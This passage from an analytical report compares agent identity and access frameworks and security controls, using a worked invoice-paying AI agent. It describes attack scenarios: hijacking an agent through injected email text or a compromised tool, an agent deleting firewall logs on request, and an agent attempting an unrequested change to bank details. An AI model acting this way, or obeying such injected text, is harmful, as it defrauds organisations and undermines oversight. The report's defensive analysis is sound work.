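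Surapani and colleagues go further and suggest tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its whole configuration, including its model, system prompt, tools and memory. Any change, including a new tool the agent installed for itself, would invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. Agents would need frequent re-approval, because even correcting a spelling mistake would change the fingerprint. An agent that updates its memory during every task would constantly lose its credentials, so a company would probably have to leave memory out of the fingerprint.

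Changes to code are harder to detect. If the server runs on the company's own machine, the administrator can install one reviewed version and block automatic updates, but this also delays security fixes. If it runs on the vendor's machines, the code can change while the description and its fingerprint stay the same, so the company has to rely on narrow credentials and on limits at the receiving service. The US agencies' October practices advise organisations recovering from an incident to rebuild from verified copies, including tool configurations, which is possible only if someone saved them beforehand.

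A tool may change owners without changing anything that a program can check. If the vendor of the payments module sells it, the same code keeps running under the same name, and the next update comes from a company that the manufacturer never assessed. The manufacturer can require notice of a sale in its contract with the vendor. But it probably has no contract with the volunteer who wrote a free MCP server, so the administrator has to check who publishes each new version before installing it.

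## What do the published frameworks for agents require?

The manufacturer's administrator can draw on several frameworks that government agencies and industry groups have published for organisations that build or use agents, most of them in 2026. They all call for giving an agent its own identity, keeping its access small and temporary, and recording what it did. They are much less definite about how small the access should be and how long it should last, so two assessors could examine the invoice agent under the same framework and disagree.

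### Who wrote them, and for whom

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the main government text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American partners, announced it on 1 May. The text is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies that develop, sell or run agents. The agencies call their advice "best practices" and accept no liability for the results of following it.

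The most detailed industry text is the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which is written for security managers, architects and engineers. The coalition, a project of the standards organisation OASIS, approved the paper on 20 March. Contributors came from IBM, Google, Amazon, Cisco and other companies, several of which sell security products. Following the paper is voluntary, but it uses the wording of internet standards, with MUST for a firm requirement and SHOULD for one that an organisation may set aside for a good reason.

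NIST has published two texts. The first, a draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues from February 2026, consists mostly of questions for the public. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post published on 27 October for agencies, companies and standards bodies, sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote them with two NIST colleagues and a researcher from MITRE, a non-profit organisation. The tenets impose no legal duty on manufacturers.

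Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and covers human accountability and user training as well as what agents can access.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It lists risks, such as an attacker changing an agent's goal or an agent misusing its tools, so a company can't comply with it as it would with a rule. The six agencies list it as further reading and also recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system.

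### Seven demands side by side

The table compares the joint guidance, the coalition's paper and NIST's tenets. The last column is based on the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

| Demand | Six agencies | Coalition for Secure AI | NIST tenets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each agent is a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates | Agents "MUST be modeled as distinct identities" | Each agent is accountable in its own right and traceable to whoever launched it |
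| Least privilege | "the minimum required for its task" | "task- and context-bounded entitlements" | Access is minimal |
| Short-lived access | Credentials "expire when the job is complete" | Delegation tokens last "seconds to minutes" | Access is temporary |
| Decisions outside the model | A "centralised policy decision point for each request" | Checks "at each hop" and at the final tool or service | What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try |
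| Human approval | Required before "high impact actions" | "High-impact or irreversible actions SHOULD require" a person or another extra check | People step in when the stakes rise |
| Records | Agents have "no write access to logs" | "immutable logs" of permissions, delegations and actions | The agent can't alter the trail, and tampering shows |
| Revocation | "revoke elevated rights immediately when finished" | Companies MUST revoke a retired agent's identity and tokens | Access is revocable |

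The invoice agent's original setup, with every tool switched on, fails on least privilege under all of these texts. The results begin to differ once the company has made a reasonable effort to comply.

### May an agent pay invoices at all?

In the strictest sentence of their joint guidance, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, which reads suppliers' bank details and can pay up to 10,000 euros at a time.

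One of the agencies' scenarios involves a very similar agent, which an organisation uses to handle purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

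But much of the guidance would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. For example, the agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a person's approval for high-stakes ones. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. One assessor could therefore reject the invoice agent immediately, while another could accept it as a later stage of a careful rollout. The plainer wording supports the first assessor, but the second assessor's reading fits the whole document better.

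The coalition instead sorts agents by what they can do and by the sensitivity of what they can reach, and puts financial operations in the highest category for both. Companies may use agents in that category if they apply the full set of controls. The coalition's main worked example is an invoice-processing agent that checks purchase orders, proposes payments and makes small ones automatically. Two assessors would probably agree on the category for the manufacturer's agent, since the coalition names both the kind of agent and the kind of work.

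The manufacturer could more easily justify the agent under the joint guidance if the agent only prepared payments and the clerk released them. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, which may carry less risk. Ordinary software can match an invoice to a purchase order once someone has entered both, so the company may need a language model only to read the emails.

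### A separate identity

An invoice agent that logs in as the clerk would fail the requirements of all three texts. An assessor can check for this by asking whether the bank sees the agent's name or the clerk's.

What counts as one agent is less clear. In February, Booth and colleagues asked whether the data that identifies an agent should be permanent or last only for a task. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a persistent identity for the agent's whole life and a separate one for each running copy. In the coalition's invoice example, the company registers the agent's code, configuration and policy once, then issues an identity to the copy that runs.

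The paper describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share a service account, but under its adoption plan, companies eliminate shared accounts in the first phase. If the invoice agent and the checking agent share an account, an assessor could cite the paper to either pass or fail them. They would fail under the joint guidance, which requires each agent to have its own keys.

The agencies also make the easily tested demand that a company keep a register of trusted agents, refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it, and periodically compare the register with the agents actually running. The comparison would expose an old copy of the invoice agent left on the server.

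Both texts also call for attestation, a cryptographic proof that a program is running the code it is supposed to run. The manufacturer could obtain this proof for the host program on its own server, but the model runs at an outside AI company, which would have to prove that nobody had replaced the model. The agencies would require agents to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code". The coalition requires strong attestation from high-risk agents only "where feasible", so one assessor might accept the AI company's assurance while another demands the proof.

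### How narrow is least privilege?

The agencies ask organisations to limit an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires, but they don't define a task. Suppose the administrator cuts the invoice agent from 16 tools to the seven it needs to file, check, record and pay invoices. The agent would pass if an assessor treated all of that work as the task, but it would fail if the assessor treated the task as "pay this week's approved invoices", because four of the seven tools have nothing to do with paying.

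Each assessor could quote the joint guidance in support. In an appendix on basic precautions, the agencies recommend the minimum access "required for each role", which favours the first assessor. They also recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times needed, and adjusting it for each sub-task, which favours the second.

The coalition's wording favours limits for each task. It also gives a sample rule for an invoice agent, the closest any of these texts comes to stating an actual scope. The agent may make a payment if:

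- the person it acts for is an accounts payable analyst;
- the amount is no more than 5,000;
- the supplier is on an approved list;
- a risk score is below 70.

An engineer could put this rule into a policy engine with little change, but it would leave the manufacturer poorly protected because it doesn't check the amount against the invoice or the bank account against the supplier's record. It also doesn't limit repeat payments or the total paid. The coalition presents the rule only as an example and recommends monitoring for sudden increases in payments, but a company that copied the rule could believe it had met the requirement for least privilege.

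The rule also depends on a risk score, and the coalition doesn't explain how that score is calculated. If one company's software scores a payment at 60 and another's scores it at 80, the same rule allows the payment at the first company and blocks it at the second.

The texts also don't specify who should choose the scope. The agencies give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and direct their demand for minimal privileges mainly at vendors and operators. In the invoice example, either the company that sells the payments module or the manufacturer that switched on all its tools could be responsible. The coalition calls for a register that records each agent's owner, but doesn't make the owner responsible for deciding how much access is enough.

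### How would anyone test it?

The agencies recommend penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, as well as regular audits and outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions. These checks can show that an agent has a dangerous permission, but they don't establish that it has only the permissions it needs. The agencies also give no score or threshold for passing.

The agencies say existing methods for evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real use. They say these weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

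The coalition proposes a test it calls "prove control on demand". A company should be able to show from its logs which agents were active at a given time, what permissions they had, whom they acted for, and which policy justified each action. The test is specific enough for two assessors to agree on the answers. But a company could pass even if an agent had every permission in the accounting system, as long as the company had recorded those permissions accurately.

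A pilot by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone shows what testing a policy might involve. The companies used an AI system to turn contract terms into rules for access to their networks. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, they tried each policy without enforcing it, had a person approve risky changes to identities, and introduced the policy gradually. They also fed the system contradictory and incomplete data to find weaknesses in its decisions. The results come from the companies' own account of a proof of concept, so they need outside confirmation.

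The manufacturer could test the invoice agent the same way. It could run a month of past invoices through a copy of the agent, remove one permission at a time, and see which tasks failed. Any permission whose removal changed nothing could probably be deleted, though the company might need to keep a few for rare cases such as refunds. If an assessor specified the invoices and the tasks in advance, another assessor could repeat the test and expect much the same result.

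### Short-lived access and revocation

The agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete. Read strictly, this would rule out a one-hour token for an invoice agent that finishes in ten minutes, unless the company cancelled the token early. The coalition's guideline of "seconds to minutes" for delegation tokens is less demanding but sets no maximum, so assessors might disagree about whether a 45-minute token is acceptable.

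Old systems can make this requirement hard to meet. The coalition allows narrowly limited API keys for simple agents doing low-risk work, as long as the company replaces the keys over time. The exception doesn't cover agents that make payments. If the manufacturer's bank offers only a long-lived key, the manufacturer would have to keep it in a gateway that the agent can't read, and an assessor would have to decide whether that is good enough.

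The coalition says that a company retiring an agent MUST revoke the agent's identity, its tokens and any rights passed on to other agents. If the company withdraws one delegation but keeps the agent in use, it SHOULD cancel everything that depends on that delegation. So if the clerk withdrew the invoice agent's permission halfway through the week, the company could let the checking agent keep its token for a while and still comply, provided it had a good reason.

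The agencies recommend revoking higher privileges as soon as a sub-task ends and automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The automatic reduction could stop a hijacked agent before anyone reads an alert, but it could also interrupt legitimate payments at the end of a quarter, when the agent pays far more invoices than usual.

None of the three texts states how quickly revocation has to work. The coalition aims for "near real-time", which could mean two seconds or two minutes. An assessor can measure the delay by revoking the agent's access during a harmless test and timing how long the bank and the accounting software keep accepting its requests. The manufacturer would then need to decide whether that delay is acceptable, given how much the agent could pay in that time.

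### Decisions outside the model

The texts agree most closely that an agent shouldn't authorise its own actions. The agencies want a central service to decide on each request, and they prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. In one scenario, a customer support agent receives broad access when it starts, then relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses the stored decisions to reach customers' accounts, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

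The coalition emphasises where to enforce the decision, and says companies MUST check each step in a chain of agents and check again at the final tool, interface or data system. The manufacturer can put a gateway in front of the bank, but it can't make the bank compare each payment with an approved invoice. An assessor who insists on a full check at the bank would fail almost any company whose bank accepts ordinary account-wide credentials. A more lenient assessor would accept the gateway if the agent has no other route to the bank.

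For highly capable agents, the coalition also requires gateways to fail closed, meaning they block any request they can't check. An assessor could test this by switching off the policy engine and having the agent propose a small payment. If the payment goes through, the agent fails. The drawback is that a fault in the policy engine stops all automatic payments, so somebody has to repair the engine or make the payments by hand.

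The texts differ on whether another model may take part in the decision. NIST's tenets include deterministic access decisions, meaning the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The agencies also want constraints that agents can't override, but they suggest having a second agent check new tasks against the policy and several agents approve moderate-stakes actions.

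A second agent may catch an accidental mistake by the first, but it protects much less against an attacker if both run on the same model, since the same text may hijack both. If the manufacturer had a checking agent approve each 4,800-euro payment, an assessor using the joint guidance might count this as a valid control for a moderate risk, while one using the tenets would still look for a fixed rule. The manufacturer would be safer with the fixed rule, and could add the checking agent as an extra safeguard.

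### When a person has to approve

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action. Their examples, chosen because mistakes could do serious damage, are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They don't set an amount above which a payment counts as high-impact. They ask the organisation to classify each action by its likely effect, its probability and whether anyone can reverse it. They also say that designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary, so the agent can't exempt itself.

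Two organizations could follow this advice and set very different limits. The manufacturer might consider a 4,800-euro payment routine, while a small charity might consider it serious. That flexibility is sensible, but an assessor then has to judge both the organization's classification and whether the agent follows it.

The manager has approved the twelve invoices on the weekly list, but nobody approves the twelve payments. One assessor could accept the list as prior approval because the enforcement point allows only payments that match it. Another could object that the manager never saw the payments and that a bank transfer is hard to reverse. The coalition's example would support accepting the list for small amounts, since its agent pays those automatically and asks a person about larger ones.

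In August, NIST also listed "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among the poor practices it saw in early use of agents, along with shared credentials and overly broad access. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, warned at the Authenticate 2026 conference that policies must avoid "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An assessor who counts approval prompts as evidence of safety could therefore favor a design that overuses them.

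### Records

Assessors should disagree least about the requirements for logs. The coalition lists what a log entry should contain, including the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the decision and its reason, and the version of the policy. Each entry should also include a shared code that links it to entries from other agents working on the same task. An assessor can pick one payment and check whether its entry is complete, then try to change the log using the agent's account.

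The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to write anywhere in the file system. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The invoice agent has a less obvious version of this problem. It can delete messages from a mailbox that holds the suppliers' original emails, which an investigator would need after a fraudulent payment. Even if the company protects its official log, the agent could still destroy the best evidence. The company should therefore disable the deletion tool or keep copies of the emails elsewhere.

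The agencies go further than the coalition by asking organisations to monitor an agent's internal reasoning. That reasoning may help explain a strange payment, but it is no more reliable than the PocketOS "confession". The agencies also acknowledge that detailed logs become large and repetitive, which makes important events hard to find. For the invoice agent, a short record of each call and the rule that allowed it would be more useful than pages of reasoning.

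Companies can also learn from actions they blocked. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the voluntary practices NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the invoice agent tried to change a supplier's bank account without being told to, and the gateway blocked it, the manufacturer could record a near-miss and ask why the agent could see the tool for making that change.

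### What NIST has left open

Unlike the other texts, the concept paper contains questions rather than requirements. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might communicate what it intends to do, and how to link a person's approval to the agent that acts on it. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has gathered from several sources, and whether its user may see the combined answer. This last question concerns the gap Surapani and colleagues found in limits on accumulated information.

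More than 600 people and organisations responded, and NIST drew on their comments when it wrote the tenets. It also extended the tenets to consumers, whereas the February paper had concentrated on agents inside companies and set aside outside agents from untrusted sources.

The tenets are meant to work together. For example, NIST proposes to stop the confused deputy problem by combining clear delegation, least privilege, deterministic decisions and a policy kept separate from the agent. If the invoice agent met only the tenet on identity, the payment to the fraudster would still go through, although the bank would know which agent had made it.

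NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so an assessor who demanded full compliance today might fail companies for lacking something they can't yet buy. Galluzzo told the conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his team begins this kind of project. He also said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that more of them favoured adapting.

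NIST plans to run demonstrations with commercial products, then publish a practice guide with designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory. The guide could settle some disagreements between assessors by showing a working configuration, but a laboratory example won't specify how much access a particular manufacturer's agent needs. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis, so the advice may change before the guide is published.

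### Voluntary advice and legal duties

A manufacturer wouldn't break the law merely by ignoring all of these frameworks, but a contract can make them binding. If a large customer requires its suppliers to follow the joint guidance, "the minimum required for its task" becomes a contractual term, and the two sides may argue about what the task was. A company that accepts such a term would benefit from attaching its own list of tools, limits and token lifetimes.

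The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Such a policy can assign responsibility only within the company, so it can't determine whether the bank, the software vendor or the manufacturer bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. At the Authenticate conference, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Those rules would be of little use to a manufacturer that pays its suppliers by bank transfer. Established law also covers delegation, but it was written for human representatives such as estate agents.

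The EU AI Act creates binding duties, but many office agents will fall outside the strictest ones. The duties closest to the frameworks' requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. This category doesn't include paying a supplier's invoice. The provider of a high-risk system must design it to keep records automatically, allow human oversight and resist attacks. A company that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

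An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties could apply to the manufacturer if it gave its agent a second job, such as ranking applicants for the accounts department. The Act would then require the manufacturer to keep records and provide human oversight, but it doesn't specify which tools the agent may have or how long its tokens may last.

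## How do these frameworks compare with existing software security standards?

Long before it installed an invoice agent, the manufacturer probably had to show customers or auditors that it controlled access to its accounts. The standards it used for this predate agents, but its original setup, with all 16 tools switched on, would have violated several of them. These standards also have established assessment methods, which the joint guidance of May 2026 and NIST's tenets largely lack.

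Some of these standards cover the safeguards in a running system, others cover how developers build software, and others cover how an organisation manages its security. A company can do well on one kind and badly on another. For example, a vendor may write a payments module carefully, but the manufacturer that uses it may still give it a credential for the whole bank account.

### Safeguards in a running system

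NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of about a thousand controls, counting the optional enhancements that strengthen a basic control. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Organisations start from a baseline, a set of controls that NIST selected for systems of low, moderate or high impact, rather than implementing the whole catalogue. The invoice agent would probably count as moderate, since a failure could cause the manufacturer serious but not catastrophic harm.

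Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. CM-7, for example, requires a system to provide only the capabilities that the organisation lists as essential. An assessor then follows a companion publication, SP 800-53A, to examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the mechanisms. Once the manufacturer has listed the tools its agent needs, two assessors should reach much the same result. But if the manufacturer lists all 16 tools as essential, an assessor who accepts the list will pass all 16.

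SP 800-207, which NIST published in 2020, describes zero trust. Companies used to trust most requests that came from inside their own network. Under zero trust, a request's location is not a reason to trust it. A policy engine decides whether to grant access based on who is asking, the condition of their device and other facts. A policy enforcement point then carries out the decision. A gateway between the invoice agent and the bank has the same design. R Street, a US think tank, recommends zero trust for agents, along with strong identity management, to keep one failure from spreading through an agent's work.

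Zero trust needs to be somewhat stricter for AI agents. SP 800-207 describes access that a company grants one session at a time. An employee's intentions seldom change much during a session, but a single email can redirect an agent halfway through. The manufacturer would have to treat every tool call as a new request, which SP 800-207 permits but doesn't require.

A hijacked agent also passes the usual checks, because its credential is genuine and its server is in good condition. NIST SP 800-207, written before language models were connected to banks, warns that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker has no authority to do, which is the confused deputy problem again. It adds that such agents may log in with a simple API key where a person would need stronger proof.

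### The invoice agent's safeguards in SP 800-53

The table matches nine controls with safeguards for the invoice agent.

| Control | Safeguard for the invoice agent | Transfers unchanged | Needs interpretation | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Three tools for the weekly payments | The rule covers programs that act for users | Whether the task is the whole job or this week's payments | A method for setting new limits with each request |
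| CM-7, least functionality | Web module removed, unneeded tools switched off | Disabling whatever the system doesn't need | Whether a tool is a "function", like a network port or a service | A way to approve programs in advance when the model writes new ones |
| AC-4, information flow | No payment uses an account number taken from an email | Rules on which systems may exchange data | How to label emails and the model's summaries of them | A dependable way to follow data through the model |
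| IA-9, service identification | The agent has its own identity at the bank | A program proves its identity before it connects | Whether a new model or system prompt makes a new agent | A record of delegation from clerk to agent to sub-agent |
| AU-12, audit records | A log of every call, decision and rule | Recording who did what, when and with what result | Whether to log blocked calls and the text the model read | Reliable evidence of why the model proposed a call |
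| AC-3, access enforcement | A gateway compares each payment with an approved invoice | Software enforces the permissions | Whether the gateway, the MCP server or the bank must check | A running total across many permitted calls |
| AC-2, account management | A register of agents and the people responsible for them | Reviewing accounts and disabling old ones | Whether each copy or sub-agent needs its own account | Automatic cancellation of everything an agent passed on |
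| SI-10, input validation | The host removes free-text notes from supplier records | Checking formats and permitted values | Whether an ordinary email with a hidden instruction is "valid" | A reliable test for instructions hidden in data |
| SC-39, process isolation | A sandbox for the code runner | Keeping programs apart on one machine | How strong the separation has to be | Protection against misuse of an approved connection |

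AC-6 needs the least adaptation, because it already applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf. If an assessor found that the agent could change suppliers' bank accounts and that no part of its job required this, the assessor could already fail the agent under AC-6. What counts as the task would still be disputed, but assessors have long had to decide whether a clerk's access should match the clerk's whole job or only that day's work.

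Identity is a harder case because IA-9 isn't in any of NIST's baselines, whereas the moderate baseline includes AC-6, CM-7, AC-4 and AU-12. The baselines do include IA-2, which requires an organisation to identify each user and link that identity to the processes acting for them. An invoice agent that logs in as the clerk arguably satisfies IA-2, since the system has identified the clerk and the agent is a process acting for the clerk. Yet the OpenID Foundation group called this arrangement the most pressing security threat to agents. A company could therefore meet the moderate baseline even if its logs can't distinguish the agent from the employee.

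Two other useful controls, AC-25 and AC-23, are also outside the baselines, so a company that implements only the baseline for its type of system would have neither. AC-25 calls for a reference monitor, a tamperproof checker that the system always invokes and that is small enough to analyse completely. It is the closest match in the catalogue to a policy enforcement point that applies complete mediation. AC-23 covers protection against unauthorised data mining, and a company could use it to limit how many records an agent may query.

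Even AC-23 does not limit the total an agent can learn or do over a long task. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends that CAISI explore risk budgets, which come closer. They would cap an agent's cumulative exposure, as a spending limit caps its payments. However, there is still no unit for measuring information in such a budget.

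AC-4 works well between systems, where a normal use is a firewall rule that lets the payments server contact only the bank. The catalogue also has enhancements for labelled data, which suit a policy that bans account numbers from emails. However, a label on an email doesn't automatically carry over to a sentence that a model writes after reading it. Most products don't track data as CaMeL does, and an assessor can't require a company to enable a feature its software lacks.

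An agent's logs may satisfy AU-12 and still lack the evidence an investigator needs. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An investigator may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the system can respond differently the next time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering changing its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, to cover such evidence.

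How much process isolation is enough remains an open question. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of comments that companies and others sent to NIST, reports that Cognition AI argued for virtual machines instead of containers. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a program escape its container. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in how others judge its design, but the technical point is sound. Either arrangement could pass SC-39, and a manufacturer that only needs an agent to add up a spreadsheet may reasonably choose the cheaper one.

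### How developers build the software

SP 800-218, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, covers work done before anyone installs the product. Developers who follow it define security requirements, protect source code from tampering, review and test the code, and fix reported vulnerabilities. For the invoice agent, these practices apply to the host program's vendor and whoever wrote each MCP server. A test with negative numbers, for instance, would have caught the budget error in *Concordat*.

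SP 800-218 recommends that developers ship software with secure default settings, a practice that bears directly on permissions. The framework doesn't mention agents' tools, but a payments module shipped with its "release a payment" tool switched off would follow this practice better than one shipped with every tool on. A vendor could argue, however, that customers expect the full set.

SP 800-218A adds practices for generative AI and large general-purpose models. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as identifying the parts of a model that are critical for security and good ways to protect them. These practices matter to the manufacturer mainly because an outside AI company runs its model, and an attacker who altered that model could affect the agents of all the AI company's customers. But protecting the model does not narrow the permissions that the manufacturer later grants its agent.

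The Computing Community Consortium, a US research body, objects that much of cybersecurity takes place after an application is designed or deployed. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, it encourages NIST to create incentives for building security into AI from the start. SP 800-218 already describes how to do this for ordinary software, so vendors lack incentives more than guidance.

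Customers also need to know what they are buying. Some US federal contracts already require a list of the components in software. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) proposes a mandatory AI bill of materials, which would add the model, the surrounding program, the tools and any outside agents, with the origin, version and known vulnerabilities of each. Mallah wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The manufacturer could use such a list to identify which of its modules contain a flawed component, but it would still need a separate list of what each module may do with its accounts.

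### NIST's overlays for agents

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through control overlays. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system, sets some of the values the catalogue leaves open and adds advice on applying the controls. Many organisations already have staff and procedures for implementing the catalogue, and NIST reasons that they can manage risks from AI with methods similar to those for other software. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST expects companies to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

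In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. It aimed to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first two drafts by the end of June and to release the volume on agents last. It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

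In early December 2026, the project page still listed both agent overlays only as proposed use cases, and the only overlay text it offered was the January outline. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use the new term. The work continues as before. NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so a thorough search for the overlays needs both the old and new names.

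The outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. Its draft advice for AC-6 extends least privilege to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. It suggests unique identities for the services that train, run and monitor a model, and service accounts that can reach only particular data and computing resources. It also provides for changes to permissions during a system's life. An assessor could use this advice to object to an invoice agent that shares an account with another program.

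NIST worked through eleven controls as examples. It added advice to all eleven but didn't change the wording of any requirement. It recommended how to fill in the blank for only one, on vulnerability scanning. That recommendation adds scans at deployment and after significant changes, but leaves the regular interval to the organisation. If the agent overlay follows this pattern, an assessor will have better advice about the invoice agent but the same rules to enforce.

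An overlay can still require more than a baseline by adding controls the baseline leaves out. Six of the eleven examples aren't in the moderate baseline, including one on preventing data from leaving the system. An agent overlay could also add IA-9 and AC-25, which would prevent an agent from working under a clerk's name.

Until then, the outline for predictive AI is a poor substitute. It includes only AC-6 from the first five controls in the table above. NIST assumes that organisations already use the moderate baseline, so it had less reason to repeat CM-7, AC-4 or AU-12. A system that only makes predictions also has fewer tools to restrict. NIST calls its list incomplete and asks for suggestions, including controls that aren't in the catalogue.

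A company could also look at NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organises security work by the outcomes an organisation wants. The National Law Review reported that NIST released a preliminary draft of a version for AI in December 2025. It may help the company set priorities, but a list of outcomes gives less direct guidance on how to configure an agent than a catalogue of controls does.

### Adapt the old standards or write new ones?

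NIST asked the public about this in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The questions covered threats, safeguards, assessment, and ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access (NIST, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments on the request. The request was separate from the concept paper on agent identity that NIST published a month later.

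*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adaptation. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards.

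Wallsten and Oh Lam read extending existing standards, rather than creating a parallel framework, as the most common position. They list Amazon, Microsoft, the Information Technology Industry Council, the research centre CSET, Hitachi and USTelecom among those who took it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called agentic AI an evolution, not a new paradigm. The Coalition wants NIST to build on established work and focus on what is unique to agents.

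This is practical because the manufacturer's auditor already understands SP 800-53, and a second framework with its own vocabulary would make the company document the same firewall twice. The Coalition adds that NIST should issue guidance early and revise it often because agents change so quickly. That is easier with an overlay than with a new standard, though NIST's timetable shows that overlays can be slow too.

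Large suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer the standards they already meet. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them meaningfully more secure. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that a particular rule, such as requiring an agent's permissions to expire, would have this effect.

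Mallah makes the fullest case for requirements specific to agents. He thinks NIST's existing frameworks have three gaps: they assume that a system can be attacked only in a fixed set of ways and responds predictably to each input; they don't resolve conflicts of authority between users, developers, platforms, agents and sub-agents; and they don't address failures that arise when many agents interact.

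The argument about predictability is weaker for access controls than for testing. AC-6 has always applied to people, and least privilege is useful because people are unpredictable, can be fooled and sometimes steal. In testing, a conventional program that rejects a malicious input once will usually reject it again. CAISI repeated its attacks and found that an agent may not, so an assessor who tries each attack only once could overrate the agent's security.

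Mallah's argument about authority is stronger. SP 800-53 covers a process that acts for a user, which is only the first step when the invoice agent passes work to a checking agent. The clerk's request, the developer's system prompt and the host vendor's settings all affect what happens, and no control in the table specifies whose limit applies when they conflict. The Better Identity Coalition, which commented alongside the Cybersecurity Coalition, describes a related gap in existing bot-detection systems, which mostly try to block automation and so can't recognise an agent that a person has properly authorised.

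Failures across many agents are also hard to cover with a standard that assesses one system at a time. Two companies' invoice agents could each pass and still fall to the same attack because they share a model. Mallah argues that certifying each agent separately would create a false sense of security. Neither company could do much about this alone. The model's supplier, or a regulator that can see many customers at once, is better placed to act.

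The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Mallah accepts that least privilege and zero trust carry over to agents, and like Amazon and Microsoft, he asks NIST to extend its frameworks. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats access control as a long-standing concern to which agents add new difficulties.

The sharper disagreement is over how firm the extensions should be and who should check compliance. Mallah wants permissions that expire unless someone renews them, a person's approval for irreversible actions, and risk assessments by people with no commercial interest in deploying the agent. He also wants monitoring software that can shut an agent down without prior approval. The trade associations in Wallsten and Oh Lam's review want voluntary guidance that leaves such choices to companies. For the invoice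 agent, expiring permissions would add little work. An automatic shutdown could interrupt legitimate payments, so a company should test it before relying on it.

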